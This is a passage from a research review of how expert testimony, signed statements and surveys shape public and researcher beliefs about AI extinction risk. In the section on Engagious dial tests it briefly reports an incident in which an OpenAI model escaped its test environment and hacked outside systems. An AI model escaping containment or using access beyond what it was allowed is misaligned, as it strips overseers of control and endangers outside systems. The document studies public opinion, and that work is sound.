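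Readers accepted the message more when the article showed the evidence, but they did not support climate policy more. Kim's mediation analysis suggests that the demonstrative version worked mainly because readers felt it threatened their freedom less. Researchers on reactance blame this sense of threat for resistance to consensus messages. That would put consensus cues at a disadvantage, since they rely on deference and explain nothing. The comparison with consensus cues is imperfect, though, because expert testimony need not include how many experts agree.

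Kim's experiment named AI as the author of half the articles but did not test beliefs about AI. The stated author made no direct difference to persuasion. The comparison between testimony and evidence is still relevant to AI, but evidence is easier for a climate scientist to show than for someone forecasting extinction. Scientists can measure rising water in Miami and explain it to readers. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can explain the reasoning, but has no measurements of past extinctions by AI to show.

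### Experts who warn about their own product

The beneficial-AI experiments give some reason to expect that a warning would raise perceived consensus, as messages on nearly every topic have done. They give much less reason to expect that it would increase worry, because the emotional part of their effect came through hope. In the 27-country climate study, the effect on worry was barely detectable.

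Distrust of AI researchers could weaken their message about AI's benefits and strengthen their message about its risks. Researchers benefit when people think well of AI, so a suspicious reader can dismiss their optimism. The same reader may find it harder to explain why researchers would call their own work dangerous unless they believed it. But some readers will suspect that the warning is also self-serving, for example as a way to make the product sound powerful or to win regulation that keeps smaller competitors out.

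*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests by the research firm Engagious, which played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. According to Engagious, this made the catastrophic risks seem much more plausible.

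The comparison fits Kim's result that evidence works better than testimony, but supports it only weakly. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Three company heads also don't represent a consensus of researchers well. More surprisingly, the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, worry may matter less to support for AI regulation than the gateway model's proponents would expect.

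The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies developing AI in fourth place. People may not believe the same groups they want in charge, but the ranking suggests that "independent scientists agree" would be a better opening than "the heads of AI companies agree". Many AI researchers work for those companies, so it is not always honest to describe a survey of the field as showing that independent scientists agree.

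Scientists' support may also be more persuasive when ordinary citizens share it. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* describes four studies, with about 55,000 people in total, by researchers there and at Princeton University. Americans were especially likely to back solutions supported by both scientists and ordinary citizens, even when government and companies opposed them. The pattern held for AI policy as well as for vaccines, electric vehicles and other topics. In two of the studies, people chose between policies or products that differed mainly in who supported or opposed them, so even a weak preference for scientists could decide the choice. The studies also tested endorsements of solutions, so they do not show that scientists can convince people that a danger exists.

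A more direct comparison would give people the same AI risk information from different sources. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains data from such an experiment with 635 Chinese adults. The experiment varied whether the risk was visible and whether the information came from scientists, AI companies, governments, traditional media, science influencers or an AI, and it measured credibility and fear of AI. The dataset's description gives no results. With about 106 people per source, a comparison between scientists and companies could reliably detect an effect size of about 0.4, but not one as small as the climate message's effect on worry.

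## The 2023 extinction-risk statement in polls and media experiments

The May 2023 statement is the best-known AI message that relies on its signatories, but pollsters have mostly used it as a survey question. They ask people whether they agree with the sentence, which calls for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) asked 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement appeared. They estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

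Elsey and Moss worked for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that paid for the poll itself and kept the answers to three further AI questions for private analysis. They recruited people through Prolific, an online panel whose members take surveys for money, and used a statistical model to adjust the results for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. The model cannot correct for every difference between people who join such panels and people who don't.

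### Agreement with a sentence

Someone who already feared AI could agree with the statement without knowing or caring who signed it. To find out whether the signatories persuade anyone, a pollster would have to show the names to only some respondents, but Elsey and Moss gave everyone the same statement. Their report describes the signatories but doesn't mention telling respondents about them. Some respondents would have known anyway from the recent news coverage.

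Other pollsters have used the same sentence and got very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two of these polls and adds answers from the audience at a Harvard event.

| Who answered | When | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
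| Audience at a Harvard book talk, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

The pollsters used different samples, so the 11-point difference between the first two rows does not show a rise over the month. The low figure for undergraduates fits Elsey and Moss's estimates, in which 18- to 24-year-olds were the age group most likely to disagree, although a majority of them still agreed.

After the Harvard talk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Nate Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study, is president of an institute that warns of extinction from AI. The audience had just heard an hour of arguments and discussion, so the change does not measure the effect of signatures.

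People can also agree with the sentence without worrying much about AI. In the June 2023 poll, 68% of adults said that in their daily lives they worried at most "a little bit" about AI's negative effects. Since 59% agreed with the sentence, at least 27% must have agreed while worrying no more than that. These answers are consistent, just as most people would want their government to prepare for a pandemic even though few worry much about one.

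Elsey and Moss also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and they estimated that 13% of adults would say exactly zero. They report that in the April poll, which used a verbal scale and shorter time periods, 66% called extinction "not at all likely". The question format probably explains much of the difference.

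These figures suggest that the statement has one advantage over an extinction estimate such as the researchers' 5%, because it contains no number that could lower people's answers.

### Worry before and after the statement

Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 adults the same question about daily worry in April 2023, before the statement existed. Elsey and Moss report that 71% worried at most a little in that poll (the original April report gave 72%), compared with 68% in June. The share who worried "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%.

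Elsey and Moss expressed the change as a probability. If someone picked one adult at random from each month, the June adult would be the more worried of the two 52% of the time, counting ties as half. With no change, this would be 50%. If worry follows a bell curve, the probability converts to an effect size through

0.52 = Φ(d / √2), which gives d ≈ 0.07

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. That is close to the climate message's effects on worry, which were 0.05 in the 27-country study and 0.11 in the large American one.

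The two polls cannot show that the statement worked about as well as the climate message. They questioned different people, and Elsey and Moss say the true change could be negligible or even slightly negative. Other news about AI appeared between April and June, including Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his warnings about the technology. Everyone in the June poll also read the statement during the survey, possibly before the question about worry, so the survey itself might have caused any real increase.

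The comparison could also hide a larger effect. Suppose that a fifth of Americans had heard of the statement by 2 June, and that it raised their worry by 0.35 standard deviations, a big effect for one sentence. The average across the population would rise by only

0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07

Asking poll respondents whether they had heard of the statement wouldn't solve this problem, because people who follow AI news were probably more worried about AI to begin with.

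Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used Google searches as another before-and-after measure. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement came out, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues see little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures have increased public interest in regulation. The searches suggest that the statement made a small, brief impression, but they are a poor measure of support for regulation, since people who want AI companies regulated have no particular reason to search for the term.

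### Why some people disagreed

In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents whether they agreed with the statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed by reason, with some comments counted under more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
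| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The sample was small and unweighted, so the exact percentages don't describe Americans in general. The most common objection was to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people said AI was less serious or less urgent than these, and others named climate change as a better priority. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3% said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Some of these people might support action on AI if they weren't asked to rank it beside nuclear war.

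None of the reasons concerns who signed the statement. The nearest is a comment that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which might refer to the signatories or to anyone who fears AI. Respondents may not have known who signed, or may have known and not cared. The names may still have persuaded some people, but those people would be among the respondents who agreed, and Rethink Priorities did not sort their comments. People are also often wrong about why they hold an opinion.

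The signatures might counter some of the listed objections better than others. Several people argued that AI can only do what humans program it to do. Learning that leading AI scientists signed the statement gives them a reason to doubt this, since the scientists presumably know how AI systems work. It gives people who think climate change is more urgent much less reason to change their minds, because AI scientists have no special knowledge of which problem is more urgent.

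### News articles, videos and headlines

Nearly three months before the statement appeared, Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, described a study of news articles and videos about extinction risk from AI. Alexia Georgiadis ran it for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks and considers it "imperative to educate the public" about them. She conducted ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and answered again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

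That rise of 6.8 percentage points is about five times the average rise among people who read a real argument in the AI Impacts poll. The longer and more vivid material may explain part of the gap, since videos worked better than articles. But Georgiadis had no control group, and participants could easily see that a video about killer AI was supposed to make them more concerned. She also measured how many participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time, which averaged 40%. That figure doesn't subtract people who moved the other way, so it would be above zero even if everyone changed their answers at random.

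Georgiadis did not vary expert authority separately from content. Each item had its own speakers, arguments, length and format. Readers who commented on the summary explained the results differently. One credited the strong performance of a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking to his reputation as a genius. Another doubted this and pointed to James Barrat, a smooth speaker who appears in the same clip. A third suspected that longer items worked better. The study cannot determine which of them was right. To find out, an experimenter could keep the clip's script and replace Hawking with an unknown presenter.

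Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran much stronger experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists tested a common criticism of the extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They preregistered three experiments, all run in 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom.

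Participants read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic: existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

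The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently lower ratings of immediate harms. The perceived impact of these harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third experiment did not reproduce the fall.

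Some of the effect may be a general increase in alarm. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, almost two thirds of their effect on ratings of the catastrophes they described. The control group read nothing about AI, so bringing the subject to mind could have contributed to both increases.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments compared kinds of risk. They did not compare the same warning with and without attribution to scientists, so the effect of any expert quoted in an existential headline cannot be separated from the effect of the catastrophic message itself.

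In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks, but the main questions asked what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter, rather than how worried people were. The likelihood question also had a ten-year limit, which favours harms that have already begun. People rated the potential impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if they had human extinction clearly in mind.

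*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that these experiments leave open whether existential warnings affect funding, regulation and what institutions pay attention to. The same question applies to the signed statement, because its organisers could have succeeded by persuading a few ministers and newspaper editors, which a survey of the public would not detect.

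### Choosing the most compelling message

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each message was shown about 3,500 times in total.

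Jobs came first, followed by children, and existential risk came last. According to the body of the paper, existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the result by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

This method ranks messages fairly reliably, but it has no zero point, so a message about extinction could make someone more concerned and still lose every round to a message about their job. Participants also predicted their own behaviour, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not observe whether anyone signed a petition. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower a theme's average. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist.

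Trippenbach and colleagues varied both the theme and the persuasive tactic of their messages. They report that messages about jobs and children worked better when they described a risk than when they appealed to consensus. This comparison has limited bearing on expert warnings of extinction because it concerns other themes, and because an appeal to consensus can be a claim that most parents agree, with no experts involved.

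Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. One co-author works for Blue State and another for the Centre for Future Generations. Their paper recommends campaigns about jobs and children, so the result supports the strategy they favour. But they believe that AI could cause extinction, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings don't move other people.

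Two weeks earlier, another campaigning organisation had obtained a different result. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 2,000 American adults rated reasons not to develop advanced AI. The top answers concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power, which are dangers the institute campaigns on. Both results can be true, because people may regard extinction as the best reason to stop and still be readier to sign a petition about their children. But each organisation asked the question that suited its message, and neither tested whether naming an expert makes a warning more persuasive.

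### Other signed statements

Polling on an earlier letter hints that mentioning signatories has little effect on support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov asked Americans about a pause in three wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, so the sample told about the signatories differed from the others by at most three points. Rethink Priorities summarised the results in an April report but did not say whether YouGov assigned the wordings at random.

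Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral version, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% support. People who learn that leaders are divided have less reason to defer to those who signed, which might explain the lower figure. But one of the YouGov wordings also included a statement of opposition, and it got 60% support. Differences between the two organizations' samples could explain the gap just as well.

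Later statements differ from the 2023 sentence in ways that would affect an experiment. An October 2025 call organised by the Future of Life Institute demanded a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Agreeing with it means endorsing a policy, whereas the 2023 sentence only sets a priority. The institute's poll earlier that month found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because the poll covered a similar demand without the signatures, it gives a rough baseline for measuring what the signatures add.

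In July 2026, AI company employees signed their own letter. Employees are interesting signatories for an experiment because they can know as much about the technology as their chief executive, but are less likely to be advertising it and may risk their jobs by speaking out.

### A test of the signatories

To measure the effect of the names, an experimenter should show everyone the same sentence and change only the attribution line beneath it. The actual signatories include researchers, company heads and public figures from outside AI, so every version in this table could be truthful.

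| Group | What people read | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral paragraph about AI | |
| 2 | The sentence alone | 2 minus 1 gives the effect of the sentence |
| 3 | The sentence, signed by AI researchers | 3 minus 2 gives the effect of the researchers' names |
| 4 | The sentence, signed by heads of AI companies | 4 minus 3 compares the two kinds of signatory |
| 5 | The sentence, signed by public figures from outside AI | 3 minus 5 gives the effect of expertise beyond that of fame |

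Each signed version should name the same number of people. If one group saw hundreds of researchers and another saw three chief executives, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the number or the profession mattered. The names should also be about equally famous, which is harder because few AI researchers are as well known as Sam Altman. Describing the signatories by profession alone would avoid this problem but would make the statement less like the one people saw in the news.

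After reading, participants would estimate how many AI researchers out of 100 agree with the statement, because readers may infer wide agreement from a long list of signatures, much as the Oregon petition's list lowered people's estimates of the climate consensus. Participants would also say how much they worry about AI and whether they support particular laws. At the end, they would say whether they had seen the statement before, because someone in the second group who remembers the signatories has in effect read a signed version.

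Existing evidence gives conflicting predictions about whether the messenger matters. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 69% included AI researchers and international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety, and AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower, which favours researchers as messengers. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the nearest existing model for this design, the messenger made almost no difference. Warnings about AI's energy use raised support for regulating AI companies by 7.6 points on a 200-point scale when they came from a scientist, compared with 5.4 points for the scientist and journalist versions combined. The scientist's apparent advantage was not statistically significant.

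Such a small advantage would require a large experiment. If 59% of people agree with the sentence alone, and researchers' names raise this to 64%, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 0.05² ≈ 1,480

An experiment with five groups would need about 7,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting a ten-point increase would take only about 360 people per group, but the climate experiments give no reason to expect a line of names to change opinions that much.

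## What AI researchers think their colleagues believe

AI researchers read the same surveys and signed statements as everyone else, but the experts behind them are their colleagues. A consensus cue can correct a researcher's view of what her colleagues believe if that view is wrong, but it can change her own beliefs about AI only if she also gives weight to theirs. Psychologists call a belief about other people's beliefs a second-order belief. A study measured these beliefs in detail among AI researchers in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

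### A survey that asked researchers to predict its results

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. In May and June 2022 they presented 32 statements about controversies in the field, and respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree", or declined to take a side. Respondents then predicted what share of active NLP researchers would agree at least weakly with each statement, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team counted each range as its midpoint, so 20–40% became 30%.

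The team borrowed this design from David Bourget and David Chalmers's surveys of philosophers. They suspected that a field's "received wisdom" is often what most of its members believe most of their colleagues think, and that nobody had checked whether those beliefs were accurate.

The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The conference version, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), gives these averages for the four statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and major risks, and for two of the statements that respondents predicted least accurately.

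| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
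| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |

As a group, NLP researchers predicted their colleagues' views on catastrophe unusually well. Their average prediction was one percentage point too high, compared with an average miss of about 12 points across all 32 statements. Telling them that 36% of NLP researchers considered such a catastrophe plausible would have corrected nothing on average, but telling them what their colleagues believed about scaling would have surprised most of them.

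The accuracy on AGI may be partly luck. People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the errors. The average predictions ranged from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Actual agreement with the two AGI statements was close to the middle, so uninformed guesses would have been about right. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the accuracy on catastrophe, because 37% is near the bottom of the range of predictions.

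Individual respondents did much worse than the average. Over all the statements, the typical error was 18.5 points among people who felt "slightly confident" in their predictions and 20.9 points among those who felt "completely confident". The wide ranges account for part of this, since someone who correctly picked 20–40% for catastrophe still counts as six points off. But large individual errors can easily hide behind an accurate average. Suppose that 55 out of 100 respondents had picked 0–20% for catastrophe and 45 had picked 60–80%:

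0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 70% = 37%

The average would be almost exactly right even though nobody had picked the right range. Telling these people the true figure would raise 55 estimates and lower 45. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the message had no effect.

The catastrophe statement also drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and would have agreed with a milder version, so the team believes that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all. "Plausible" could also mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. Twenty-three percent of respondents both considered such a catastrophe plausible and expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world.

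The respondents were also unrepresentative of the field. Of those surveyed, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association, and about three quarters followed NLP discussions on Twitter. Some apparent misperceptions could therefore come from the sample differing from the field. For example, respondents predicted that 61% would say private firms have too much influence, and 77% did. Since 73% of the sample worked in academia, the prediction may have been closer to the field's actual view than the survey result was. Likewise, respondents who correctly predicted each other's views on catastrophe may have been wrong about the 95% of their colleagues who did not take the survey.

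All these figures predate ChatGPT and the May 2023 statement. Michael and colleagues were already wondering in 2023 how much GPT-4 had changed opinions, and researchers today have heard far more from worried colleagues than they had in mid-2022.

### More recent predictions about colleagues

The closest recent measurements are about other subjects. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts estimated what share of citizens will believe that digital minds (computers with experiences of their own) exist ten years after the first one is created, and predicted how their peers would answer. Specialists in AI research and policy predicted a median answer of 53.9% from their group, and the actual median was 57.5%. Forecasters predicted 57.5%, and their actual median was 64%. Experts in philosophy and the sciences predicted 61.7%, and their actual median was 66%.

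None of these gaps was statistically significant. The experts may have known their peers well, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest error. All three groups erred in the same direction. The question is also only distantly related to AI risk, because the experts were estimating their peers' predictions of what the public will think.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, as quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

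The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. An expert who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" thinks it almost impossible that most of them will. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference. The experts were predicting what their colleagues will say in 2030, so nobody can yet tell whether they misjudge one another.

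Published surveys may have made researchers' beliefs about each other less accurate. In Karanam, about 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worries them most. In the latest AI Impacts survey, half put the risk at 10% or more. Both figures are accurate, but a researcher who saw only the first would probably disagree with one who saw only the second about how common concern is.

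### Changing minds and changing what people say

A cue can also change a researcher's behaviour without changing her beliefs about AI. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers privately think AI could cause a catastrophe. Each of the 40 will say so in public only if she believes at least 30 colleagues agree, because she doesn't want to look like a crank. If they all believe only 20 agree, none of them speaks up, and their silence seems to confirm the low estimate.

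A survey reporting the true figure would lead all 40 to speak. The number of public warnings would rise sharply, even though a comparison of extinction estimates before and after would show no change.

Michael and colleagues may have found a case like this on another subject. In their survey, 67% of respondents agreed that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value, but the average prediction was 48%. The team suggests that people critical of the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public. It also worries that young researchers avoid topics they consider important because they think the community doesn't value those topics. On catastrophe, the average prediction was accurate, so there is no sign that researchers were generally keeping quiet in 2022, though those who guessed 0–20% might have felt freer to speak after seeing the result.

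The same result could have discouraged other researchers from speaking up. A worried researcher who assumed that most of her colleagues shared her concern would have learned that nearly two thirds did not. An organiser who wants to make concern respectable therefore needs to know what researchers assume before publishing a figure, particularly if it shows that only a minority are concerned.

Some people think AI researchers say much less about existential risk in public than their survey answers would suggest. The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes their public discussion as "wildly out of step" with a survey in which half of them saw at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. A commenter questioned whether the survey supports this conclusion. Researchers may stay quiet because they fear their colleagues' opinions, but they may also fear their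 employers or feel they have nothing useful to say about a 10% risk. Some respondents may also have answered 10% without thinking much about it before or since.

Even anonymous answers may not reflect only private beliefs. Michael and colleagues think that some of their respondents agreed with a statement because they identified with the camp that usually makes it. A survey team could separate belief from willingness to speak by asking respondents for an anonymous estimate of extinction risk, then asking whether they would sign a public statement under their own names. If a cue changed only the second answer, it would have made concern more socially acceptable without increasing it.

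### How many opinions 2,778 researchers amount to

A researcher who learns something new about her colleagues may still have little reason to revise her own estimate. They share much of their evidence, so whatever misled one of them probably misled many others. Statisticians can express this as the number of fully independent opinions that would be as informative as the group's average:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

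Here n is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. For the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey and a correlation of 0.3, the result is

2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

The formula works because each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is individual. Averaging more estimates shrinks the individual part but not the shared part. If a typical researcher's estimate is off by 10 percentage points, the average of 2,778 independent estimates would be off by only about 0.2 points. If the researchers' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be off by about 5.5 points.

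| Number of researchers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Estimating the real correlation would require comparing many of the researchers' forecasts with what happened, and there are no such outcomes for human extinction. The wide spread of their answers doesn't show that the correlation is low, because estimates that differ by 50 points can still all be too high, or all too low, for the same reason.

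A researcher who considers herself about as well informed as her colleagues should adopt the group's average, because it contains the mistakes they all share but not the ones specific to her. Although the group's opinions carry only as much information as 3.3 independent ones, that is still more than her opinion carries alone.

The researcher's gain almost disappears only when the correlation is very high. At 0.9, an outsider who knows nothing about AI gains 1.1 opinions' worth of information from the survey, while the researcher, who starts with one opinion, gains only 0.1. A cue can therefore be useful to the public but add almost nothing for the researchers it describes.

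How much a researcher gains from learning her colleagues' opinions depends on whether they know things that she doesn't, and in AI they often do. A specialist in medical imaging may know little about how language models behave when they pursue goals over several days. Someone who tests unreleased models at a large company has seen evidence that university researchers can't get. People who work from different evidence should make less correlated errors, which makes their combined opinion more informative. This is a good argument for telling researchers what particular groups of specialists believe, but a weaker one for showing them a single figure for the whole field, in which a few well-informed answers have little weight among thousands of others.

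Surveys of American Meteorological Society members offer a parallel. Many members are weather forecasters who do not study the climate, so they work in a related field but are not the specialists whose agreement is usually cited in messages about climate change. Members who perceived more agreement among climate scientists were more likely to accept that humans have caused most of the recent warming.

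One would expect this if experts learn from neighbouring experts, but the evidence is only correlational. As with the public, members' own beliefs could have shaped their estimates of the consensus, and political views could have influenced both.

### Researchers who dispute the AI Impacts survey

AI researchers can challenge a consensus cue in ways that most of the public cannot, because they received the survey invitation and saw the questions. Scientific American reported several objections to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, complained that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

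His complaint about the assumption applies to the question in which respondents divided 100 points among five outcomes, but not to the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, which did not include the assumption that such machines will exist. The doubt about careful analysis applies to every answer in the survey.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and he thinks such vague ideas distract people from more urgent problems. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little evidence of that distraction among the public. But his regret is still a problem for anyone who cites the total of 2,778 respondents, because readers would assume that all of them stand by their decision to take part.

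Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised how the survey chose its invitees. It drew them from six publication venues, none of which was a conference devoted to AI ethics. Mitchell ignored her own invitation, as she generally does with requests from strangers, and suspects that junior researchers and people eager to be heard are more likely to reply. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk from AI.

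Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that asking about it doesn't have to exclude other concerns. She answered the charge of bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction. She added that she didn't know what all her colleagues at AI Impacts believed about the risk.

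In *FAQ*, Grace (October 2025) defended the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have based their decision to take part on their views about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few could have quit in protest. The 15% response rate was also well above the 4% she reports for the University College London survey. She argued that trying to please funders would make no sense when the team spends about $100,000 to reduce bias by paying respondents.

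Grace accepts that some people refuse to respond because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not responded. Only 12 did so, and 2 of them mentioned harm they expected such research to cause. She thinks refusals based on opinion are unlikely to make up as much as 10% of non-respondents, and says that even 10% would have a small effect.

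A rough calculation supports her. In 2023, 85% of those invited did not take part, so a tenth of them would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose that all of these refusers would have put the risk at zero and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The median for everyone invited would then lie at this point in the respondents' answers, counted from the lowest:

(50 − 8.5) / (100 − 8.5) ≈ 45%

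Grace reports that the answer at the 45% point is still 5%, the same as the published median. The weak part of the calculation is the assumption about the other non-respondents. She compared some of their characteristics with those of respondents. Women were less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, but gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Neither difference seems large enough to overturn the result, but non-respondents could still hold different opinions for reasons unrelated to these characteristics.

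Her best evidence that activists did not produce the 5% is that people who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This answers the charge of bias but supports Dietterich, because one of those two options was illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this", and colleagues can learn little from such a guess. However, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, so leaving out those who had thought least about it would not make the results more reassuring.

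Grace answers the objection that researchers have no valid basis for such forecasts by saying that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Even unreliable guesses can refute that claim. This is a sound defence of the survey as evidence of what researchers believe, but it gives another researcher much less reason to adopt the 5% as her own estimate.

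Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) have since published the 2023 survey in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Peer review won't settle how to measure opinion in the field. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the newest round "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", but the group's previous round had 2,778 respondents, a discrepancy that a researcher looking for a reason to dismiss the results would notice.

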